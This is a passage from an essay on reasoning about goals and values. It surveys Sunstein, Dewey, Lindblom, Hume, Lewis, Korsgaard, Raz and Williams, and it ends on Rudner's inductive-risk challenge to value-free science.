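She also fails the completeness condition, because there are many trades between lives and hours that she can't rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers think rationality doesn't require a ranking of options such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that it be possible to fill in the missing preferences without breaking the other rules. The councillor passes this test, since she could fill them in using any fixed figure in her range.

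A person's ranking of options may stay incomplete even after careful thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists goods that have no common measure as one of the four main challenges to expected utility theory. It's hard to say whether the life of an ascetic monk contains more good than the life of a happy libertine. The two lives don't seem exactly equal either, because giving the monk a slightly better breakfast wouldn't make his life the better one. If so, reasoning can't settle some choices, and a partial ranking is enough only when it happens to compare the options at hand.

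Another way to decide without fully stating a goal is to settle for an outcome that is good enough. A county that wants fewer than ten road deaths a year can stop looking when it finds a measure that achieves this. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that perfectly rational people often seem to choose this way even when they know better options exist. This saves a lot of work, but someone still has to set the threshold.

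### Agreeing for different reasons

In the table, a councillor who values a life at 100,000 hours and one who values it at 500,000 will vote the same way. People can also agree when their reasons have nothing in common. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) described what he called incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a result, and usually on some modest reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. They may all accept a 60 mph speed limit, and that it applies to Jones, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment. Some may want to protect endangered species because they think we have obligations to nature, others because they worry about ecosystems, and others because an obscure plant might contain a useful drug.

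Sunstein was mainly interested in judges, who have to decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues with very different views. He thought they should use no more theory than a case requires, partly out of respect, since they can then avoid attacking each other's deepest commitments. He also quoted Stephen Breyer's explanation of why the US Sentencing Commission had relied on past practice instead of devising a rational scale of punishments. Breyer said the members couldn't devise one because there were good arguments pointing in every direction. He suggested that anyone who doubted this should rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and compare the list with their friends' lists.

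This seems to describe accurately how a lot of law gets made, and it shows that a group can reach a decision without a shared goal. It doesn't show that people can decide without values, because everyone who wants to save the species has a reason for wanting to. The agreement may also break down if the facts change. If botanists discover that the obscure plant has no medical use and no effect on its ecosystem, only the people who care about nature for its own sake will still want to protect it. And people can agree on something terrible. Sunstein concedes that these agreements have obvious disadvantages, and that broad principles have a larger place in democratic politics than in the courts.

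People can also agree on a principle but not on what follows from it. Legislators have often been able to set up regulatory agencies only by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable", or should leave "a margin of safety". Such goals are too vague to decide anything, and Sunstein observes that people who were never party to the agreement then have to make them specific. A legislature that states its goal vaguely therefore leaves part of the choice of goals to officials.

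### Whether the goal comes first

So far, the people in these examples have had their values, however rough, before they looked at the options. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), the American philosopher John Dewey argued that this order is often wrong. People usually start to deliberate because something has interrupted what they were doing, and they have only a rough idea of what they want. They find out what an end involves by working out how they could reach it, what they would have to give up and what else would follow. Dewey thought it irrational to treat the end as fixed before learning any of this.

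*Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log that could bridge it is narrow at one end, her balance is bad, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. She concludes that getting to the lake isn't so attractive after all.

This is a sensible way to behave, but it isn't clear that her values have changed. She may like the lake as much as before. She has learned that going there probably involves a fall or a bear, and if asked that morning, she would have said she'd rather skip the lake than go and get hurt. In the formula, P changed and u stayed the same.

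Another of the examples supports Dewey's view better. A man who normally wants his suits cheap and durable needs one for job interviews. He might give style more weight this time, because he has to make a good impression or because he expects to care more about clothes once he can afford them. He might decide that durability doesn't matter, because he'll wear the suit once. His usual priorities aren't enough to decide by, and he has to look at actual suits and think about what this one is for before he knows how much each quality matters.

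A decision theorist could reply that the man always preferred stylish suits for interviews and just hadn't noticed. That may be true, but saying he already had the preference seems to mean little more than that he would decide this after thinking about it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't settle this disagreement about how he comes to have the preference, because it applies to preferences that someone already has.

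### Muddling through

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom made a similar case about government in a 1959 article, *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. He contrasted two methods in a table, the first rows of which appear in the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*. In the "root" method, officials clarify their values first and then analyse the policies that might serve them. In the "branch" method, they choose values and analyse policies at the same time. Lindblom thought officials mostly use the branch method and are right to do so.

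Part of his argument is that an official can't say in general how much safety is worth compared with convenience, because it depends on how much of each people already have. But if two policies are alike except that one gives slightly more safety and the other slightly more convenience, she only has to decide whether she would give up that much of one for that much of the other. In the county's case, she has to choose between 4 lives and 300,000 hours, which doesn't require a theory of the value of life. She may not know what she thinks until she sees those figures.

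If officials can't state their objectives in advance, nobody can judge a policy by whether it meets them. Lindblom therefore proposed a different test, which the blog post *Successive Limited Comparisons (Branch)* (2012) reproduces. A policy is good if analysts agree on it, even if they don't agree that it is the best means to any particular objective. In one of his examples, liberals may have wanted to extend old-age insurance in the United States to strengthen the welfare state, and conservatives to weaken unions' demands for private pensions.

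People can agree on a bad policy under Lindblom's branch method, just as they can under Sunstein's agreements. For example, the legislators who used data on voting habits to target African Americans in North Carolina presumably agreed with each other. This weakness is more serious when agreement is the test of a good policy and not just a way to reach a decision. Lindblom also acknowledges in his table that the branch method neglects important outcomes, alternatives and values. An official who only compares small changes to present policy may never consider the large change that would have been best.

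*Incrementalism Dead yet Flourishing* reports that the evidence has grown stronger for Lindblom's main reasons for doubting comprehensive planning, which were that individuals have limited powers of analysis and that conflicting preferences shape policy. The record of his own method is more mixed. But his criticism alone would raise difficulties for any scheme that needs a full statement of goals at the start, such as the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that citizens vote on values and betting markets choose the policies.

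### Making a vague goal specific

Dewey and Lindblom show that people revise their ends as they go, but a revision could be just a change of mood, so we still have to explain what makes one revision more reasonable than another. In *Selected works on Practical Reasoning*, the American philosopher Henry Richardson describes his 1994 book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* as a theory of how we can reason about our final goals. Its central idea is specification, which means replacing a vague end with a more definite version of it.

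Suppose the county starts with the goal of "safe roads". It could specify this as "as few deaths as possible" or as "every child can walk to school without serious danger". These are rival accounts of what counts as having safe roads, rather than ordinary means of making roads safe, such as speed cameras. The choice matters a lot for policy, because most deaths might happen on fast rural roads where no child walks.

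In an earlier work, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson answers the worry about arbitrariness by saying that people should specify an end so that it fits best with all their other ends. He takes this from Aristotle, who thought that a person with practical wisdom has learned to see which of her ends a situation affects. If the county also wants healthy children and less traffic, the version about walking to school has a lot in its favour. If it also runs an overstretched hospital, it may prefer to reduce deaths and serious injuries wherever they occur.

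This account is probably the most realistic, since most public goals start out as phrases like "safe roads". But several specifications may fit equally well, and the method gives no way to choose between them. It also doesn't rule out bad ends that fit together. The madman with the button might specify "nuclear war" in a way that fits everything else he wants.

### Whether revision needs another value

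Critics of all these views can say that revising a goal still relies on some other value. The woman at the ditch gave up the lake because she didn't want to be hurt. The man changed his priorities about suits because he wanted the job. Richardson's county adjusts one goal to fit its others, and Lindblom's official must already care about both safety and convenience to find it hard to trade one for the other.

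This seems correct as far as it goes, and Dewey more or less accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an essay in which he allowed that judgement eventually comes up against "the brute act of holding something dear". He added that people can examine that attachment later. The woman might ask whether she is too afraid of getting hurt, relying then on something else she cares about, such as not wanting to live timidly.

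Every revision may rely on some value without all of them relying on the same one, just as everyone has a mother but nobody is the mother of everyone. This is enough to reject the claim that reasoning must start from a fixed goal that it never revises, but it doesn't show that people can reason to a decision without any values.

The fact that people can revise their goals also doesn't show that the revised goals will be good. The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse made this objection in a review of John Dewey's *Theory of Valuation*, written while fascist governments ruled much of Europe. Dewey had called desires reasonable if people formed them in light of actual conditions and resources. Marcuse replied that the desires behind fascism might pass that test, since fascists had considered their means and resources all too carefully.

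Dewey answered in the book that people would obviously revise their present values if they learned that these had grown out of a small group's interest in keeping its privileges, and that those privileges limited what everyone else could want or achieve. Marcuse thought this was "not obvious at all", because fascism also satisfied widespread desires for protection, for cruelty and for relief from making one's own choices. Dewey could expect people to revise their values towards freedom only because he already preferred freedom.

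I'd be too generous to Marcuse to count this as a complete victory, since he had no proof to offer a fascist either.

He held that people can verify the value of freedom only by exercising it, which won't persuade someone who would rather not exercise it. If a person knows all the relevant facts, has made her goals consistent with one another and still prefers domination, her reasoning is mistaken only if reason itself can require certain goals.

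## Whether reasoning can supply the goals themselves

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, an earlier section of the *Treatise* than the one about "is" and "ought", Hume denied that reason can require any goal. He thought that reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects, and that neither activity moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. If he cared about neither, the total would make no difference to what he did. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", where "passions" covers desires and emotions of every kind.

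Hume also argued that passions can't conflict with reason. A belief about the road to London can be false because it is supposed to match the road, but anger and thirst aren't supposed to match anything. He allowed that we sometimes call a passion unreasonable, either because it rests on a false belief (someone longs for a fruit that she wrongly thinks is delicious) or because it leads someone to choose means that won't work. But in both cases he blamed the belief. He thought that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratched finger isn't going against reason, as long as no false belief is involved.

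People often feel that they overrule their desires by thinking. Hume's explanation was that some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for conclusions of reason.

Philosophers now use "Humean" for the view that desire supplies our ends and reason finds the means. Scholars dispute whether Hume himself held this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many think he was more radical and rejected practical reason altogether, including any requirement to take the means to one's ends. The encyclopedia uses an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which a man knows his hotel is on fire. He intends to live and knows that he has to go through the open window, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs, so on the radical reading Hume can't call him irrational, though most modern Humeans do.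 Hume's text seems to favour the radical reading, because he says that even when someone chooses bad means, only the judgement is unreasonable.

### Whether only desires can move people

The standard modern argument for Hume's claim about motivation comes from the Australian philosopher Michael Smith, in a 1987 article, *The Humean Theory of Motivation*:

1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal.
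2. Having a goal means being in a state of mind that the world has to fit, whereas a belief has to fit the world.
3. To be in such a state is to have a desire.
4. So anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

The second step relies on the contrast that Wallace and Kiesewetter illustrated with the shopping trip. An obvious objection is that people often do things they don't want to do. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* gives the examples of getting out of bed, doing chores and keeping burdensome promises. Smith can answer that he is using "desire" broadly, for any state that disposes someone to bring something about. That makes his conclusion hard to deny but less interesting, because a sense of duty then counts as a desire.

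A more serious problem is that Smith's argument doesn't explain where desires come from. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out in 1970 that reasoning might produce some of them. Suppose a woman works out that she ought to visit her sick uncle, and so comes to want to. She has a desire when she sets off, as Smith requires, but she may have got it by reasoning. Humeans can rule this out only by making the stronger claim, as *A treatise of humean nature* does, that reasoning can change someone's desires only if it starts from a desire. They would say that the woman already wanted to be kind, or to do whatever she ought to do. This claim about human psychology is difficult to test, because a Humean can nearly always suggest a background desire that would explain the new one.

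Smith himself thinks that reason can do more than find means to our goals. Wallace and Kiesewetter list him among those who hold that a person has reason to do what she would want to do if she were fully rational. He also hoped that fully rational people would all want the same things. So a person can accept the usual argument for the Humean view of motivation and still think that we can learn a lot about our goals by reasoning.

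### Whether a desire could be a belief about what is good

Perhaps some desires just are beliefs that something would be good. Reasoning could then supply goals by changing those beliefs. The American philosopher David Lewis tried to refute this idea in a 1988 article.

Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, starts with a philosophy department choosing between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is an old friend of yours and very pleasant. Meane is very unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. An opponent of Hume will say that a belief moved you against all your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold, and that you had a cold desire to hire the best candidate. Cold desires are much like Hume's calm passions.

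The opponent can then suggest that the cold desire is just your belief that hiring Meane would be good. To make this precise, Lewis supposed that the strength of a rational person's desire for something, on a scale from 0 to 1, always equals her confidence that it would be good. He then used decision theory to show that this assumption leads to a contradiction.

For example, suppose a voter thinks there is an even chance that the department will hire Meane and an even chance that hiring Meane would be good, and that the two are independent. There are four combinations, each with a probability of one quarter. Her confidence that hiring Meane would be good is one half, so the strength of her desire to hire Meane is also one half. A well-informed colleague then tells her only that one combination is ruled out, the one where the department hires Meane and is right to do so. The other three now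 have a probability of one third each. Hiring Meane would be good in just one of them (the one where the department hires Neiss by mistake), so her confidence and her desire both fall to one third. Finally, she learns that the department has hired Meane. The only combination left is the one where hiring Meane was bad, so her desire falls to zero.

Lewis thought the last step was impossible for a rational person, because just learning that something has happened shouldn't change how much she desires it. In the decision theory he used, the desirability of hiring Meane is an average over the ways it could happen, weighted by how likely each is if Meane is hired. Learning that Meane was hired doesn't change those weights.

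Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, agree that there is a conflict but not that Lewis's opponents have to lose. They identify three claims that can't all be true:

- The desire for something always equals the belief that it is desirable.
- A person's desire for something never changes when she learns that it is true.
- Whether something is true is sometimes evidence about whether it is desirable.

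Humeans reject the first. Bradley and List say that the Humeans' opponents can reject the second instead, at least when the third holds. After the colleague's tip, a voter who learns that the department has hired Meane also learns that hiring Meane was a mistake, so it's no surprise that the voter's attitude changes.

Lewis could fairly answer that her attitude should have changed earlier. Once the colleague had spoken, she knew that hiring Meane, if it happened, would be a mistake, so a rational voter would have stopped wanting it then. But this answer suggests a better version of the opponent's idea. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness, and says that this is consistent with decision theory. If we work out how good hiring Meane would be on the assumption that it happens, the voter's desire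 falls to zero as soon as the colleague speaks and stays there.

Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept his version. If he's right, the mathematics doesn't decide between them. A Humean can still say that people call things good because they desire them, and an opponent can say that people desire things because they have found them good. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, avoid Lewis's proof another way, by letting what counts as good depend partly on the state of mind of the person judging. They point out that Lewis set out to refute only "one sort of opponent".

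### Whether the rule about means can stand alone

Most modern Humeans accept only one requirement of practical reason, which is to take the means to our ends. Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997) that this position is unstable. The paper is probably the most influential recent defence of the Kantian view that reason governs our ends as well as our means.

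A man who intends to save a bad tooth knows that he has to see a dentist, but he keeps putting it off because he's afraid of the drill. He seems to be failing to take the means to his end. But if his end is whatever he most wants at the moment, then his end is to avoid the drill, and he is taking the means to it. On that view nobody could break the rule that people should take the means to their ends, and a rule that nobody could break doesn't require anything. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, makes a similar point about advice. If rational principles only describe how people's judgements affect their will, then "you really ought to see a dentist" is a sort of prediction about what someone would do if he understood his situation, not a recommendation.

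So the rule about means makes sense only if saving the tooth has some authority over the man that avoiding the drill lacks. Korsgaard thinks saving the tooth has this authority because he has committed himself to it, and that he couldn't have committed himself without thinking there was a reason to save it. She concludes that reason can't require us to take the means to our ends unless it also requires us to have certain ends.

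One of several objections to this is that people sometimes adopt a goal without seeing anything good in it. Someone might decide to send a spiteful message, knowing there is nothing good about sending it, and then fail to look for the phone she needs to send it. She seems irrational in the same way as the man with the tooth, though she never thought she had a reason to send the message.

In *Against All Reason*, Finlay draws the opposite conclusion from Korsgaard's. He thinks reason does not command us to take the means to our ends, so there is no need for ends that reason requires us to have to support such a command. This view is consistent, and it may well have been Hume's. But Finlay then has to explain why the man on the windowsill seems to be making a mistake in reasoning and not just heading for a result he won't like.

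Even if Korsgaard is right, her argument shows at most that people must *treat* some of their ends as worth having, not which ends reason requires. Kant's own answer was to test the principle on which someone acts by asking whether she could will that everyone act on it. One of his examples is a prosperous man who decides never to help anybody. Kant thought the man couldn't will this for everyone, because he would sometimes need help himself. If that's correct, the man ought to take other people's welfare as a goal, however little he cares about them.

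A critic may say that this relies on the man's desire to get help. Kantians have a fairly good reply, which is that it doesn't rely on any *particular* desire, because anyone with goals might need help to reach them. It is harder to explain why he should act only on principles that he could will for everyone. He could consistently want help for himself and refuse it to others. Kant thought that reason forbids this, but the fact that people need help doesn't show that he was right.

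### Being coherent and having a reason

Suppose a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and can do so by pressing a button. If he intends to press it, his attitudes are perfectly coherent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats what he has reason to do as a separate question. A desire-based theory holds that people ought to do whatever best satisfies their strongest present desires, so it implies that he ought to press the button. On a value-based theory, he presumably ought not to, because nuclear war is not worth bringing about.

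Coherence doesn't require him to press the button either. Finlay gives the milder example of a man who plans to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary and finds that he can only get one by stealing it. Reason surely doesn't require him to steal a ring, because he can drop the plan. Many philosophers, including Broome, therefore state the requirement as a choice between taking the means you believe necessary, giving up the end, and revising the belief. The madman could satisfy it by losing interest in nuclear war, but he would satisfy it equally well by pressing the button. A philosopher who wants to say that the madman has a reason to stop therefore needs more than coherence.

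A Humean can call the madman cruel and dangerous, and if she wants to go on living, she has an excellent reason to take the button away from him. But she can't say that his goal is mistaken. Some people find this intolerable, while others think it is enough to object that he is about to kill everyone, and that calling him irrational wouldn't strengthen the objection.

### Ends worth pursuing whatever one wants

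Realists think the madman has made a mistake, because some facts about what is worth doing don't depend on what anyone wants. Joseph Raz, who gives a realist account in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), holds that the value of a beautiful piece of music, or of understanding Kant's philosophy, gives everyone a reason to engage with and respect it, whatever their goals.

Raz describes a mother, Annabel, who cares only about her career and sees feeding her two-year-old only as a way to stop the noise or avoid prosecution. Raz thinks she still has a reason to feed the child, and therefore a reason to buy food, even though feeding the child isn't one of her goals. But a would-be murderer can't create a reason to poison someone just by making that person's death his goal. For Raz, a reason to take some means depends on the value of what those means lead to.

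Raz openly assumes that value gives people reasons, so Annabel's case illustrates his view more than it proves it. A Humean could agree that Annabel is a terrible mother and that the state should make her feed the child. The Humean could add that we want to say she "has a reason" because *we* care about the child.

That explanation works less well for a case the British philosopher Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays. He knows that the agony will be his and will hurt as much as on a Wednesday, and when Tuesday comes he will hate it. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational, though it needn't conflict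 with any of the man's other present desires. Nobody else gets hurt, so sympathy for a victim can't explain our reaction, unless the victim is the man himself on Tuesday.

In 2009 the philosopher Sharon Street defended him. She argued that we call him irrational largely because we imagine a human being, whose indifference would clash with many of his other attitudes. She thought someone whose attitudes really were consistent would be extremely strange but not mistaken. She may be right that we can't easily imagine him. Still, many readers are more confident that he's wrong to choose the agony than they are in Hume's premise that only false beliefs can be contrary to reason, which gives them some grounds for rejecting the premise.

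Realism also leaves people plenty of choice. In Raz's example, Annabel has a reason to read a novel by Joseph Conrad and a reason to read one by Thomas Hardy instead, and neither choice is wrong. She can conclude by reasoning that reading either novel is worthwhile and that letting a child go hungry isn't, but her reasoning may not determine which novel to read.

### Whether reasons must connect with existing motives

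The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the main argument against realists like Raz in a 1979 paper, *Internal and External Reasons*. His example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character from a long line of soldiers. Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army, but he hates everything about military life and has no wish to please them.

Williams held that if Owen really has a reason to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist for that reason. He would have to reason from his present motives to a new motive for enlisting, and none of his present motives seems to offer a starting point. Williams concluded that the family's claim was either false or a way of saying something else, such as that they would think badly of Owen if he refused. On his view all reasons are "internal", meaning they depend on the motives a person already has.

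This leaves room for new goals, because Williams counted loyalties, emotional reactions and personal projects as motives, and he thought that good deliberation could involve imagination as well as calculation. Owen might picture army life in detail and discover that he wants it after all. But if nothing Annabel cares about could lead her, through sound deliberation, to feed her child, then according to Williams she has no reason to do it, though we can still call her selfish and cruel.

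Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a reply that compares intentions with beliefs. A person can come to believe something by looking at the evidence, without first wanting to believe it. She has a general ability to respond to reasons for belief, and perhaps she can respond to reasons for action in the same way. Korsgaard made a related point in a 1986 article on scepticism about practical reason. Williams required that a reason be able to move a rational person. If pure reasoning can move rational people, Kant's moral principles meet this requirement too. Williams would first have to show that reasoning can't do this, and that is what he and the Kantians disagree about.

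Korsgaard's reply seems logically right, though Williams still left his opponents with an uncomfortable task. Anyone who says that the madman has a reason to leave the button alone should be able to describe reasoning that could lead him to do so from his present state of mind, and no one has yet found an argument that would work on every possible madman. But people also fail to persuade committed flat-earthers, and we don't usually conclude that flat-earthers have no reason to change their minds.

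### Well-being as a goal from science

The American writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris made a bolder claim in *The Moral Landscape* (2010), whose subtitle is *How Science Can Determine Human Values*. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nothing can be good or bad except through its effect on conscious creatures.
2. A world in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it can, for as long as it can, would be bad, and any other world would be better.
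3. How well conscious creatures live depends on facts about brains, societies and the rest of nature.
4. So there are right and wrong ways to move away from the worst world, and science can in principle discover them.

The "landscape" is a map of all possible ways to live, with peaks for the best lives and valleys for the worst. Harris thinks there may be many peaks of equal height, so very different societies could be equally good.

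The third step is a scientific matter, but the conclusion also depends on the premise that we ought to promote the well-being of conscious creatures, which no scan or survey could establish. In 2013 Harris invited critics to refute him in a short essay, and the winner, Ryan Born, made this objection. Harris answered that every science starts from values it can't prove. Doctors don't have to prove that health is worth having before they study it, and no experiment could persuade someone to respect evidence if he didn't already.

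This answer is partly right. If theoretical reasoning has norms of its own, as Wallace and Kiesewetter think, then physicists rely on unproved standards too. But in giving it, Harris accepts that science doesn't supply his basic value. He also uses "science" to mean more or less any reasoning that respects logic and evidence, so his subtitle is less surprising than it sounds. His view is then quite close to Raz's kind of realism, except that he recognises only one basic value.

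The premise about the worst possible world is also too weak to support Harris's conclusions. Nearly everyone can agree that universal agony is bad, including a citizen who thinks the state may never kill a prisoner, even if executions would increase well-being. So the premise doesn't show that well-being is the only thing that matters. The county also can't use it to compare four lives with 300,000 hours of driving, since both affect well-being and the question was how much each should count. Scientists could help a great deal by finding out how the deaths and delays affect people, but someone would still have to justify a way of adding up those effects.

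### What has to come first

If the Humean view is right, reasoning can't lead to action or produce a new goal without some prior desire. That desire doesn't have to be explicit, and the person may give it up while reasoning. Dewey's man in need of a suit, for example, could start with a vague wish to get a job and end up with a goal he'd never thought of.

Kantians think a principle comes first. Kant's prosperous man can start without any concern for other people and reason his way to helping them, but only because he is already bound to act on principles he could will for everyone.

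On the realist view, value comes before goals, so a goal can be the conclusion of reasoning. Annabel could recognise that her child's life matters, notice that he is hungry, and only then make it her goal to feed him. Noticing his hunger isn't enough without the normative premise that his life matters.

Some actions may not even need a goal. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan gives the example of someone who knocks before entering your room. He knocks because that is what respecting your privacy involves, and he needn't be trying to bring about more privacy. He acts on a value, but he may not have a goal in the sense that decision-makers normally use.

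All of these views imply that Rationalia's constitution is incomplete, because evidence can guide action only when combined with a desire, a principle or a value. They differ on whether that desire, principle or value can be mistaken. If Raz is right, a council can be wrong about its goals, just as it can be wrong about its accident figures, and some people may be better than others at noticing such mistakes.

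## Values inside scientific and economic analysis

One way to combine evidence with goals is for researchers to establish the facts and for a voter, a minister or a council to supply the goals. Weber's lecture and Litt's charitable reading of Rationalia both assume something like this division of labour. It works only if the facts researchers provide don't already reflect somebody's values.

### The value-free ideal

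According to the value-free ideal, moral and political values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a claim. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, connects this ideal with the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s. Philosophers who wanted to keep science out of them separated how scientists come up with ideas from how they justify them, and held that only reason and evidence should count in justification.

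Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, explains that the ideal doesn't cover the choice of research topics, the ethical rules for experiments or the uses people make of results. It also permits "epistemic" values such as precision and explanatory power, which help scientists find truths. And since it is an ideal, finding biased scientists doesn't refute it.

Dressel gives two reasons for keeping scientists' politics out of their findings. A scientist whose politics affect her findings makes part of a decision for everyone who relies on her, without their consent. She also risks wishful thinking, because the goodness of an outcome is no evidence that it is real. Hume's law says that facts alone don't entail an "ought", and it is also true that an "ought" alone doesn't entail a fact.

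### Rudner's argument

The American philosopher Richard Rudner attacked the ideal of value-free science in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He thought the usual objections, such as that scientists have human prejudices, were too weak because they don't show that values belong to the scientific method itself. He argued instead that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

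Philosophers now call the danger of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one inductive risk. Decision theory makes the argument exact. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a probability *p* that a pesticide is hazardous. Let C(miss) be the cost of ignoring a real hazard, and C(false alarm) the cost of restricting a harmless product, each compared with the right decision in that case. If she ignores the risk, her expected loss is p × C(miss). If she restricts the pesticide, it is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). She should therefore act as if the hazard is real when

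> p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, if a miss is nine times worse. At a probability of 0.3, two regulators who agree about all the evidence should do opposite things if one uses the first threshold and the other uses the second. The same formula gives the two walkers' thresholds for taking an umbrella.

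Most laboratories use a different kind of threshold, the significance level, which is how often a test would show an effect if there were none. Suppose 30 of 100 rats dosed with dioxin, an industrial pollutant, develop liver tumours, compared with 18 of 100 undosed rats. If dioxin did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction in roughly 2 or 3 percent of experiments. A laboratory with a 5 percent level reports an effect, and one with a 1 percent level doesn't. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's admission that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. With the same number of rats, a stricter level means fewer false alarms and more misses. Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000 with the case of dioxin, noted that false alarms cost the industry money and misses harm public health.

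### Whether scientists can stop at probabilities

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses but only report how probable each one is. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine passes a test for live virus. The evidence may be good enough for someone who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but not for someone who wants to inoculate children, and neither use is part of the hypothesis that the batch is free of live virus. People use a general scientific law in an even wider range of decisions, so no single threshold of evidence could suit them all.

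Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.9. Jeffrey answered that being 90 percent confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. This seems right about private belief, but a published report does make a claim about the probability. Douglas argues that the scientist then needs a probability for that claim, and another for the next, until she accepts a claim without assigning it a probability.

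This regress probably isn't the most serious difficulty. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) reply in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that a well-run experiment puts fairly precise bounds on random error, and that researchers look for other errors by repeating studies and using different methods.

Douglas offers a better objection, that scientists have to accept some claims long before they can calculate any probability. A pathologist looking at liver slides from rats given dioxin must decide which ones show cancer, and some slides are borderline. If she counts every borderline slide as cancer, dioxin may look more dangerous than it is. She could count them both ways and report the range. That works for one such choice, but after a dozen the range may be too wide to be useful.

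Isaac Levi, another American philosopher, thought scientists could accept a hypothesis without committing themselves to acting on it. In *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960) and later work, he distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding what to do. For example, a regulator can restrict a pesticide that she believes is harmless, because she might be wrong. Levi agreed that scientists have to choose how cautious to be, but he thought this caution belonged to the search for truth and did not depend on the costs of a ban. Douglas answers that publishing is an action. Scientists know that agencies will rely on what they publish, and they are responsible, like everyone else, for the foreseeable results of publishing too soon.

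A third way to save the ideal is to hedge. The German philosopher Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can state their uncertainty openly, or make their claims conditional, until what they claim is beyond reasonable doubt. Schurz, who proved the theorem about "ought", gives the example of seismologists who think there is a 5 percent chance of a major earthquake. They shouldn't say the area is safe. They can tell residents to leave if being caught at home would be more than 19 times as bad as leaving for nothing (the 19 comes from the formula above), so that the residents supply the values.

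Conditional advice seems unobjectionable where it is possible, but it requires an audience that can use it, and a minister who asks whether a chemical is safe may have to decide by Friday. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right about Rudner's original argument, but maintains that for practical reasons advisers can't avoid value judgements, partly because of the form in which they must communicate results. For example, anyone who calls a chemical "safe" has already judged how much risk is acceptable.

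### Recent defences of the ideal

Dressel's 2022 article tests Rudner's claim on an imaginary perfect scientist. Dressel derives a threshold much like the one above, but includes the benefits of being right and separates a decision's effects on science from its effects on everyone else. The scientist has to choose how much weight to give each. She can give all of it to science, for example by asking only whether a mistake would mislead later research. So inductive risk doesn't prove that she has to use moral values. Dressel still concludes that she sometimes should, which means the ideal doesn't hold in every case.

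Uygun Tunç and Tunç defend the ideal more fully. They deny that significance levels are arbitrary. Particle physicists demand far stronger evidence than psychologists do because the two fields differ in factors such as sample size and the share of tested hypotheses that turn out to be true. Within a field, researchers with opposite politics use the same 5 percent level. A shared level also lets scientists compare and combine their results, which would be much harder if each scientist set her own level according to the stakes.

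Uygun Tunç and Tunç also criticize Douglas's account of how values may enter science. She allows values an indirect role, in deciding how much evidence to demand, but not a direct role, as evidence that a claim is true. They object that someone could lower the demand until almost any claim passed. Psychologists once showed that lax methods could yield evidence that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger. If only scientific considerations can prevent this, they argue, Douglas's account returns to the value-free ideal.

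That last step seems mistaken. A speed limit stops people from driving at 150 mph, but it doesn't determine how fast they drive below it. Scientific standards could likewise rule out absurd thresholds and leave a range in which the choice depends on the consequences of error. Douglas herself still holds that inquiry has distinctive norms that need protection, though she denies that they depend on inquiry being pure.

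The case for shared significance levels is stronger, at least for journal articles, whose readers will use them for purposes the researchers can't foresee. Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga argued in 2023 that value freedom is worth pursuing for its good effects on research even if nobody fully achieves it. Neither argument helps much when an agency needs an answer about one chemical now, because the stakes are known and keeping the usual 5 percent level is also a choice about how to trade false alarms against misses.

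### Values that define what is measured

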